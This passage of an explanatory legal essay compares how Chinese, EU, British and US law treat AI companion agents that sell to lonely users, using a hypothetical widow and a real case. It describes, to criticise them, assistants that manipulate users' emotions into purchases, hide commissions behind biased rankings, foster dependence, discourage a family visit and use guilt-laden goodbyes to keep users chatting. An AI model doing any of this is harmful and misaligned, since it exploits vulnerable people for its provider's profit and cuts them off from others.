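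The alternative is *supported decision-making*, in which a person chooses helpers who explain options, talk through consequences and communicate her decision, but she makes the decision herself. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires countries to give them access to support in using it. In 2015 Texas became the first American state to write supported decision-making agreements into law. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to try all practicable help before treating someone as unable to decide, and they may not treat her as unable merely because she makes an unwise decision.

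For Ruth, support might mean that a friend she has picked looks at large purchases with her and asks the questions Westlund's test calls for. She could still buy the cruise against the friend's advice. A provider could offer this to every user at setup without deciding who is vulnerable, and nobody would have to accept being called vulnerable to get help. This also addresses how hard it is for Ruth to refuse the assistant better than a veto would, because it gives her someone else to talk to. But the loneliest users may have no friend to pick.

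An assistant can be an excellent supporter because it will explain a contract as many times as the user needs. For some disabled users, it may be the first helper that does not also control their care. But the UN convention requires safeguards that keep support free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, and an assistant that earns a commission on the decision would not meet that standard.

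Not every relative would be a disinterested adviser either. If Ruth's daughter expects to inherit, the money Ruth spends on the cruise would come partly out of the daughter's inheritance. The daughter may still give honest advice, but Ruth is entitled to ask someone else.

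## China's 2026 rules on emotional AI services

China has set rules for how companies may build and run emotional AI services, whereas courts judge one transaction at a time, usually long after it happened. On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and four other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on July 15. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by a Japanese law firm, contains all 32 articles.

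### Dependence, decisions and leaving

Article 8 forbids providers from using emotional manipulation or similar means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun think this covers improperly steering users' spending and investments, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026).

If Ruth lived in China, this ban would suit her case better than the law of undue influence in one respect, because it applies to purchases of any size. But a regulator would still have to find that the assistant had influenced her through her emotions and that her decision was unreasonable, and a cruise can be a reasonable purchase for a widow. The ban would not help the traveler who books the more expensive of two hotels because of a biased ranking, since that choice was reasonable and emotion played no part in it.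 The Measures contain no duty to disclose commissions or to put the user's interests first.

The same article forbids providers from catering excessively to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, damaging their real relationships. It is unclear whether this damage is a violation by itself or must accompany dependence. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* presents it as an alternative to dependence, while Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins the two with "and." If both are required, a provider could make Ruth dependent as long as she kept seeing her daughter. The note that put off her daughter's visit would then be important evidence of damage, although a single polite note wouldn't prove much.

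Article 10 partly fills this gap by barring providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. However, such a goal is hard to prove, because a model may have learned clingy behavior in training without the provider intending it.

The rule on leaving is more concrete. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. That would seem to ban the teaser that kept people chatting longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, if a goodbye counts as a request to leave. The article does not cover what happens to an agent's unfinished tasks, such as a train booking that Ruth presumably still wants made after she says goodnight.

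Providers also may not give users' conversation data to third parties unless the law provides for it or the user clearly agrees, so a cruise line couldn't buy Ruth's chats. But this article does not prevent a provider from using what she has confided to pick a cruise for her without showing the chats to anyone, though China's general law on personal information also applies.

### Calling somebody when money or life is at risk

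A provider that notices extreme emotions in a user must respond with calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life or health is clearly in danger, or if she faces or has suffered a major loss of property, the provider must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. Providers must ask for these contact details when people register. Under this rule, Google would have had to ask Jonathan Gavalas for a contact when he signed up.

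The Measures treat a major financial loss as an emergency, which few other chatbot rules do. They do not set an amount, so it is unclear whether $4,800 would count, or whether that depends on the user's savings. The duty should work fairly well against outsiders, for example if Ruth told her assistant about a caller who wanted her to move her pension. It works badly when the provider causes the loss, because the provider would have to recognize its own sale as the loss and then phone Ruth's daughter.

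### Children and older people

The strictest rules protect minors. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or another virtual intimate relationship, even if the parents agree. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use any other service the Measures cover. Every provider must have a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. It must also let guardians receive safety alerts, see an outline of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

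The spending limit addresses an existing business practice. 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), from the newspaper group behind Southern Metropolis Daily, reports that some companion apps tested in April and May charged users to unlock intimate scenes and let them skip youth mode with a single tap.

Older users get much less protection. Providers must guide them toward healthy use, display risks prominently and respond to their questions and requests for help. No article provides for a spending limit or a delay before a large purchase, even as an option Ruth could choose.

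### What changed after the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published a draft of the rules on December 27, 2025. Some of the final rules are narrower than those in the draft, and others are stricter.

| Subject | Draft | Final Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Emotional interaction with a humanlike AI | Continuing emotional interaction only, with listed exclusions |
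| Unreasonable decisions | No inducing them through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps | No inducing them through emotional manipulation or similar means, to the user's harm |
| Threat of suicide | A human takes over the chat, and the provider alerts a contact | The provider intervenes and alerts a contact |
| Threat to property | Calming messages and professional help; alert to a contact for older users | Intervention and alert for users of any age, if the loss is major |
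| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives; help with naming an emergency contact | Guidance, warnings and answers |
| Training models on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The second row probably matters most for selling. Misleading information and algorithmic manipulation can distort a buying decision without appealing to feelings. The terms no longer appear in the final text, though "similar means" might still cover them.

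Because regulators dropped the ban on imitating relatives, a provider could offer Ruth a "ghostbot" like the one Figueroa imagined, with her late husband's voice, and let it book travel. It might also comfort her, and some older people would choose one knowing exactly what it was. In April regulators proposed separate rules on "digital humans," which Han Kun's lawyers say include conditions for using a dead person's identity.

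### A product that comforts and also books travel

The Measures cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only where these do not involve such interaction. An assistant that books trains and also consoles its user every night therefore very probably falls under the Measures, even if its provider calls it a work assistant.

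Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, supports this reading. She told 南都N视频 that "continuing" is the key word, and that a tool would break the rules if its maker quietly added an emotional memory and the conversations gradually became companionship. But the text leaves open whether the rules would then cover the whole product or only its emotional side. If they covered only Ruth's talks about her husband, the provider could argue that the booking screen was an ordinary tool, even though the talks had led to the booking.

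A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches an emotional service or adds related functions. A travel assistant that gains a comforting persona would clearly need an assessment. It is less clear whether a companion app that adds a payment card would, because the card is not an emotional function and the provider might claim that no new assessment is due. Regulators would have good reason to disagree, since the card turns the companion into a companion agent. They could argue that the card is a "related" function, or that new technology has significantly changed the service, which also triggers an assessment.

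If users start confiding in a work assistant, the provider hasn't launched or added anything. It would have to report once the service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, but only if it accepted that the service had become an emotional AI service. The assessment topics include crisis response, hours of use and protection of older people, but not purchases. Just Security points out that dependence is not a separate category.

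Technical standards may settle some of this. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), which discusses the draft, describes a test proposed by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing. An exchange would count as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the AI actively recognizes emotions, the results affect its output, and it writes in a structured empathetic style. Under such a test, the Measures might apply to Ruth's assistant at two in the morning but stop applying once it displayed cabin prices.

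The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin prefer to look at the relationship. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), they suggest asking whether the interaction continues over time, adapts to a particular user, goes beyond the task and serves mainly to build a bond. That describes Ruth's evenings well. However, they would limit the rules to services whose main function or feature is an emotional relationship, so a companion agent sold as a travel assistant might not be covered.

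The Measures probably do not cover homemade agents, because they apply to services offered to the public in China, and a person who runs an AI girlfriend on OpenClaw at home serves only one user. Latham & Watkins also thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

### Shutdowns, campaigns and fines

The largest companies responded by separating companionship from their main products. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its custom AI characters on June 30. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, announced in early July that they would close theirs on July 15. All three kept their general assistants. Zhang says the companies closed the characters because users had created too many to check individually. ByteDance sent its users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app.

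This separation makes it harder to build a companion agent out of a custom character, but people can still grow attached to the general assistant that remains.

Enforcement has focused on sexual content and minors. One commentator told 南都N视频 that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 AI characters for violations, which may include removals from before July 15. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reports that the national regulator announced a four-month campaign on July 20 to protect minors online, and that its targets include suggestive AI characters. The newspaper group's reporters had found such characters on one app, including one portrayed as a 16-year-old girl, on the day the Measures took effect. Minors can also get around identity checks by registering with an adult's ID or phone number, according to Just Security.

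No fine under the Measures seems to have become public by early December 2026, and no reported case concerns a purchase. If another law sets a penalty, that penalty applies. Otherwise, regulators can warn a provider, order it to correct the problem and suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). Fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan apply only if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

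The maximum fine for a purely financial harm is therefore about $15,000, less than half a percent of the $3.3 million a year that the biased hotel ranking earned. A large provider would fear the order to stop the service far more than the fine.

### Protecting the relationship, or policing it

The best case for the Measures comes from Just Security, which argues that a product can do harm by creating dependence even if it never produces dangerous text. It also argues that American state laws deal mainly with suicide and children, while China also protects adults and assesses services before launch. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan adds that what people confide reveals their weak points, which an AI can then use to influence their decisions. The experiments with friendlier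 models and manipulative goodbyes give these arguments some support.

Critics object first to the rules' vague terms. Zhang, who is generally sympathetic to them, told 南都N视频 that there is no numerical standard for when a service is inducing addiction or when a user's emotions require a human to step in. A provider may break the rules by acting too late, or report a user to her family over a bad day by acting too early.

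Dong and Wang also object that the Measures identify vulnerable people by age alone. Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36, would not have been in any protected group. Dong and Wang propose using questionnaires and monitoring behavior to find users with fragile mental health, and would require a named contact's consent before such users could use an AI companion. Elsewhere they write that the contact should advise rather than control access, which is hard to reconcile with requiring consent. Their proposal would also require companies to collect even more intimate information.

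Privacy is already a serious problem, because a provider cannot detect distress or dependence without analyzing private conversations. Singer and Sheehan report the scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat might make a crisis worse. The final text dropped the draft's provision for a human to take over the chat, along with a duty to tell the authorities about users who posed major safety risks. But providers must still keep logs, and the limit on sharing conversations does not apply where the law provides otherwise.

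The Measures also serve political control. The article that bans emotional manipulation also bans content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism," an official term for unwelcome views of the past. Even before the Measures took effect, notices of blocked messages could interrupt private chats, according to The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It's a problem for Beijing* (2026). The rules limit companies' ability to exploit a user's trust, but they don't stop the government from shaping what a trusted companion writes.

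The rules most immediately hurt people who lost their AI companions. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) reports that Li Linlin, 24, cried for days over losing her AI boyfriend. She had exchanged about 700,000 words with him over two years. Another woman had given an AI character the cloned voice of her boyfriend, who died in a car accident in late June. Four days after she finished, she learned that the character would disappear. She told 中国新闻周刊 that it felt like losing him again (*“擦边”，一夜终结*, 2026).

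A third user, Cheng Lu, had consulted her AI companion about her health, her finances and whether to buy a bottle of water before an exam. She had started using it during a bad period when people around her dismissed her troubles as self-pity. The regulators worry about this kind of reliance, but closing the service did not give her anyone else to talk to.

The Measures did not order these shutdowns. They allow AI companionship for adults and encourage it for older people. They require notice before a service ends, and Doubao gave its users less than two weeks. They also give users the right to copy their chats. Some people loaded their chat histories into other apps to try to recreate a lost AI partner, but the smaller apps that kept running may be run less carefully than the ones they had to leave.

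## Consumer law in the European Union, Britain and the United States

Consumer law in Europe and America mostly deals with the sale, while China's Measures focus on the user's emotional relationship with the AI and treat a bad purchase as one possible result. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would set the first EU rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf.

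The Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force. *Digitalregeln*, a collection of German experts' reactions (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), cites a timetable under which the Act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, anyone in Ruth's position would have to rely on older laws.

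### Pressure under the present directive

The Act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 law that bans misleading and aggressive selling throughout the EU. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new law keeps the Directive's substance, so its main concepts would still apply.

Under the Directive, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and this causes or is likely to cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Directive defines undue influence as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

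The courts also have a doctrine called undue influence, but a judge applying it looks at one claimant, and can infer the influence from her trust and a transaction that calls for an explanation. Under the Directive, somebody has to show pressure. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in 2019 in a case about the phone company Orange Polska, whose couriers brought contracts to customers' doors and waited while they signed. It held that the waiting was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for example, the courier warned that any delay would mean worse terms. By that standard, it would be hard to call an assistant aggressive for mentioning ships in a friendly way every few days. It would be much easier to apply the term to the companions that sulked, blocked and threatened in Chen and Hiniker's interviews.

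In other respects the Directive is more useful to consumers than the doctrine. It has no minimum transaction size, so it covers a monthly subscription as well as a house purchase. Authorities can also act against a practice that is likely to distort consumers' decisions before any victim sues. Since 2022, consumers harmed by an unfair practice have had a right to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or ending the contract.

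It is unsettled whether Ruth's provider holds a "position of power", but the Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive helps her. It gives the example of a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and picks that moment for emotional advertising. A provider that knows the date of Ruth's wedding anniversary could similarly time an emotional advertisement for a cruise to that date.

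Her simplest argument would be that the assistant made a misleading omission, which does not require pressure. Hiding the commercial purpose of a practice can count as such an omission, and an assistant that recommends a cruise without mentioning its commission has arguably hidden that purpose. The Directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including showing search results without disclosing that a seller paid for a higher place. This might cover the biased hotel ranking, although the provider could reply that the hotels paid for bookings, not for rank. Another blacklisted practice is telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood depends on the purchase. A companion's claim to exist solely for its user is similar, but software has no livelihood, and the ban covers only appeals to buy.

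BEUC, an umbrella group of European consumer organizations that tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI in 2026, supports keeping these general rules. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) calls the Directive a "safety net" beneath narrower laws such as the AI Act, but one that urgently needs reworking.

### Significant harm under the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover,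 whichever is higher.

These bans are not limited to purchases, and they apply even if the company did not intend the distortion. But the harm threshold excludes most of what a commercial companion would do. A widow who is talked into a cruise at the market price spends some of her savings but gets a holiday in return. A regulator might call the harm significant if the cruise cost a third of what she owned, but probably not if it cost a twentieth.

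According to the Act's preamble, harm may accumulate over time, so years of paying for an unnecessary $250 plan could in principle count. But the cause would be hard to prove, because a regulator would have to show that the assistant's techniques changed Ruth's decisions, and that her own tastes or an honest recommendation would not have led to the same ones. Gradual influence leaves poor evidence of this. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument had an effect too small to distinguish from zero, even with more than 3,000 participants. Shopping decisions may well be easier to influence than political views, but a case about one customer has no control group.

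The second ban protects lonely people poorly. Ruth is 74, so her age could bring her within it, but the assistant plays on her grief, which a widow of 40 would share. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude loneliness from the "social situation" that the ban covers, because anyone can experience it, but they accept that the ban on manipulative techniques might apply. Jonathan Gavalas, who was 36, would have had the same difficulty with the second ban. Under the ban on manipulative techniques, the argument would have been about whether Gemini's replies amounted to such a technique, since the harm was beyond dispute.

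### Three settings for a buying agent

The Digital Fairness Act addresses agents through the contracts they make. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without a human having to intervene. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, so it may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. An agent meets the definition even if the user approves every purchase, so Ruth's assistant would qualify.

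Article 26 contains the main duties. They apply to any trader who offers such a system to consumers, whether it is a shop's own assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, the consumer must actively choose one of three settings the first time she uses the agent:

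- She confirms every contract it proposes.
- She confirms only some contracts, using criteria that she sets, such as a maximum price.
- She lets the agent conclude contracts without asking.

A consumer may change how much autonomy she gives the agent at any time, and the trader must send her a record of her choice that she can keep. Before the agent asks her to approve a purchase, it must give her the key information, including the price and the seller's identity. She keeps her ordinary consumer rights even if she chose full autonomy.

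One clause overrides the user's choice. If the provider earns money from suggesting a contract, or has a conflict of interest because of its ties to the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the user's confirmation. Legal 500 calls the clause a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification." It is narrower than the duties that Marks or Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, because it lets the provider keep the commission and does not bar the commission from influencing the recommendation. It does give honest providers an advantage. For example, an agent funded by subscriptions could book a hotel while its user slept, but one funded by commissions would need confirmation first.

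In the example of the two hotels that both paid a commission, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask before booking either one. Travelers would see the conflict of interest but not necessarily the other hotel's lower price, and the provider would still earn more from each traveler it persuaded. It is unclear how many travelers the disclosure would deter.

The clause would have changed less for Ruth than one might hope. She was already confirming her purchases. The assistant she trusts would now also tell her about the cruise line's commission, during a conversation about the cruise. She would choose her general setting on first use, which is a good time to choose because she would not yet be attached to the assistant. But she could relax it at any time, including at two in the morning on her anniversary.

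Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, considers the agent rules the most innovative part of the proposal and says the disclosure duty should stop agents from becoming "double agents." The Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work, so he is not a detached observer, but he is right that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, deals with buying agents.

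Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not govern an assistant that persuaded Ruth to move her pension. It also covers only contracts, so it would not require confirmation or disclosure for a message with no legal effect, such as the note that put off her daughter's visit.

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from CERRE, a Brussels research center on regulation, also finds that existing rules provide little guidance on who bears the loss when an agent simply buys the wrong thing. A record of the user's chosen setting would at least help establish whether the agent exceeded its permission.

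### Manipulative interfaces and addictive features

The proposal's rules on design are more relevant to the relationship between user and assistant. Article 10 would forbid traders to design, organize or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behavior. The proposal would also add ten digital practices to the blacklist, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to reverse a user's decision, and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The Commission could add more practices without a new law.

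The ban has no threshold of significant harm, which makes it much easier to use than the AI Act. It also reaches further than the Digital Services Act, whose similar ban covers only online platforms, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. It is unclear whether the word "interface" covers what a companion says. The rule was clearly drafted with buttons and banners in mind, and a provider might argue that a sentence its model writes is content shown in the interface rather than part of it. A regulator could answer that the conversation is part of the interface because users operate a chatbot through it. If the regulator is right, an assistant that kept raising the cruise every evening after Ruth refused it could be breaking the rule against repeatedly trying to reverse a user's decision.

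A definition in Article 3 may matter as much as the bans, because it would confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a *transactional decision*, the kind that unfair-practices law protects. The apps in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues kept people chatting after a goodbye without selling them anything. Under this definition, using a teaser to keep a user from leaving could be unfair even if she paid nothing, provided it distorted her decision to stay.

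Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use, and certain interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. It now appears in Article 17 and in the KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September. The KIDS Act would introduce age restrictions and safety requirements for services that include AI chatbots, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), but it would not protect older users, such as a woman of 74.

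For adults, the main duty under Article 17 is to provide an off switch. This works well for autoplay, which a viewer can turn off and still watch the film, but less well for a companion, because the assistant's warmth is what makes Ruth come back. A switch for warmth might work much like the steering vector in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which set a model's friendliness on a scale. But the people with the most reason to use it would be the least willing, and some would feel that they were making a friend less warm.

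### Vulnerability by circumstance

The present Directive protects groups of consumers who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity." Article 5(3) of the proposal adds anyone affected by a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment," wording taken from the old rules on aggressive selling. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as belonging to a category, can make someone vulnerable.

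A recent bereavement would probably meet this test. Ordinary loneliness or a gradual attachment to an assistant might not, because a court could easily find that neither is grave enough. The user may experience such an attachment as the best part of her day. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that exhaustion, money worries, distress and loneliness can all change how a person responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them.

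The rules on personalization are also narrow. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health data, and profile-based advertising to minors. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment would have banned all personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not. A provider could therefore infer from Ruth's conversations that she dreads Christmas and show her an advertisement for a cruise, as long as the inference did not amount to sensitive data and the general bans did not apply.

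Article 13 would forbid harmful personalized pricing when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable. It would stop a company from charging Ruth extra because she is grieving, but not from selling her something she does not need at the usual price. Neither article requires traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy and does little to weaken protection for users of AI companions, because the providers already hold their conversations.

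### First objections in Europe

The critics' first complaint is that attention-maximizing features would not be off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission considered requiring this but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's public consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. The respondents are not a representative sample of the public, since people who answer consultations tend to care about the subject.

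Domínguez de Olazábal compares the switch to cookie banners, the consent notices that companies made tedious to get through, and fears that users' irritation will become an argument for weakening the law. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, makes the same comparison and objects that some of the restrictions protect only minors. The comparison applies at least as well to Article 26, because users of a commission-funded agent that had to ask before each purchase would soon learn to approve requests without reading them.

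A more technical objection, which may prove more important, is that companies could use an off switch as a defense, arguing that a user who left a manipulative feature on had accepted it. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to make clear that Article 17 does not excuse a feature that the general bans already prohibit. Sibony and colleagues would also let the Commission update the whole blacklist, including its non-digital practices. They leave open whether the proposal protects people well when AI agents act for them.

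Under the subscription rules, a paid contract would begin after a free trial only if the consumer expressly confirmed it. If Ruth's assistant gave her a free month of the $250 plan, the provider would have to ask again before charging her. Busch, who is broadly in favor, points out that the rule covers only free trials, so a provider could avoid it by charging one euro for the trial.

Under the proposal, the Commission could itself investigate large cross-border cases and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, so the extra $3.3 million from the hotel ranking would not seem worth the risk.

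### Britain's fines and its "faithful servant"

Britain left the EU but kept the Directive's approach. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 defines undue influence in nearly the same words, and it already lists people's circumstances among the things that can make them vulnerable. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first.

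In March 2026 the CMA published a paper on AI agents together with guidance for businesses. In the paper, it warned that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" because it might serve the interests of the company behind it. Ruth's assistant is exactly such an agent, but the warning creates no duty of loyalty. Neither the guidance nor the joint statement that British regulators issued on October 30 can add to the law, which bans misleading and aggressive practices whoever or whatever carries them out. A British regulator would therefore ask whether the provider hid its commission and whether it applied pressure, much as a regulator applying the present Directive would.

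British buyers have one practical advantage under rules dating from 2014. A consumer who has made a contract because of a misleading action or an aggressive practice can undo it within 90 days if she has not used up what she bought, or claim a discount of 25% to 100% on most purchases. She does not have to show a relationship of trust or hire a lawyer to argue that one existed. But the rules are aimed mainly at the trader who sold her the product, so they would work well against a provider that pushed its own subscription on her and badly against a cruise line that only accepted the booking.

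British law has nothing like the three settings in Article 26 and does not require an agent to stop and ask when its provider has a conflict of interest. But it is already in force, so a regulator does not have to wait until 2030 to use it.

### American companion laws stop at conversation

The United States has no federal law on companion agents, and the states have begun by regulating companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Ruth's assistant consoles her as well as booking her trains, so the law very probably covers it.

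The law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and referring people to crisis services. Operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. No provision deals with purchases, bookings or messages to other people. Ruth knows that her assistant is an AI, and she is neither suicidal nor a minor, so its provider could sell her the cruise without breaking the law.

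New York's law, in force since November 2025, is similar. It requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. It also requires a notice that the companion is not human, given at the start of an interaction and then every three hours. Ruth, who talks to her assistant for two hours a day, would get the notice once a day, and she already knows she is talking to an AI.

Washington State went further in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which is due to take effect in January 2027. It restricts manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, such as simulating distress when a user wants to leave or presenting spending as necessary to keep the relationship. It addresses the use of an emotional bond to sell more clearly than any of the other state laws. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion kept one participant arguing until she had to pay for more messages. The law would cover her case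 only if she were under 18. Lawmakers find it easier to protect children because adults have a strong claim to make their own mistakes, but that claim is weaker when the company causing the mistake profits from it.

American law already makes an agent's purchases binding. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A federal appeals court also treated an agent's access to a shop as its user's in August 2026, when it lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. Legal 500 reports that the court held, on the evidence so far, that the user who directs the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems. Treating an agent's actions as the user's makes agents easier to use, but it also makes it harder for users to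 disown what their agents do.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked mainly about effects on children and teenagers, but also about how the companies make money from users' engagement. The FTC uses such orders to collect information, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law.

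The FTC's general powers are wider than the state laws. It can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Deceptive practices could include an assistant recommending a cruise as a friend would while concealing its commission. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh the harm. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial. The provider's best defense would be that Ruth could have avoided the injury by tapping "no." The FTC would then have to argue that dependency made it unreasonable to expect her to do so.

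Its past cases were mostly about missing consent. In 2016 a federal judge found that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents for their children's in-app purchases without the parents' consent. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made canceling difficult. That case relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, get express informed consent, and offer a simple way to cancel.

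Ruth's upgrade would fall under that statute. If the screen showed the price and the renewal, and she approved it with her fingerprint, the provider would seem to have complied. The parents' case is no better a match, since Ruth approved the charges. The FTC has good tools against companies that charge customers without asking, but much less experience with companies that influence a customer's decision before asking for approval.

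### Ruth's week under each law

The table assumes that the provider disclosed the prices but not the commission, and that Ruth approved all three actions.

| Law | The cruise | The $250 plan | The note to her daughter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Directive, and British law | Probably caught, because of the hidden commission | Caught if the provider misled or pressured her | Not caught, unless it was a way of keeping her as a customer |
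| EU AI Act | Only if manipulation caused significant harm | The same, counting harm over time | Only if it formed part of a seriously harmful isolation |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Disclosure of the commission, then confirmation | Very probably the same, since the provider sells its own product | No duty under the agent rules |
| California and New York companion laws | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
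| American federal law | Possibly deceptive, because of the hidden commission | Clear terms, consent and easy canceling required | No obvious rule |

A provider could fix most of the problems in the first two columns with a clear screen and one sentence truthfully disclosing the commission. The sale would then be lawful almost everywhere, even if the assistant had spent three months making Ruth want a cruise. The note to her daughter is almost unregulated, because no money changes hands and consumer law has little to do with family visits.

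The gap comes from how lawmakers have divided the subject. American companion laws apply when there is a relationship between user and AI, but they regulate suicide risk, disclosure and the protection of children. Article 26 applies when an agent makes contracts, and requires only that the consumer have the facts and confirm. A companion agent can fall under both kinds of law, but neither addresses whether the relationship led the consumer to confirm. A product's label also does not predict where the problem will appear. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, written before the proposal came out, criticises chatbots for often starting intimate relationships with people who only wanted an assistant.

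The European proposal may contain a way to join the two. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the Act's new rules, one of which requires the consumer's confirmation. A provider whose assistant acted hurt when Ruth declined, or pleaded with her to approve, would arguably be undermining that rule. This reading would cover open emotional pressure on her decision to confirm. It would be hard to apply to an assistant that had only been charming for three months beforehand, and it would not cover the note, because Article 26 does not require confirmation for it. Parliament and the Council could change that by extending Article 26 to messages that an agent sends to other people in its user's name.

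## Limits on what an assistant may do for a vulnerable user

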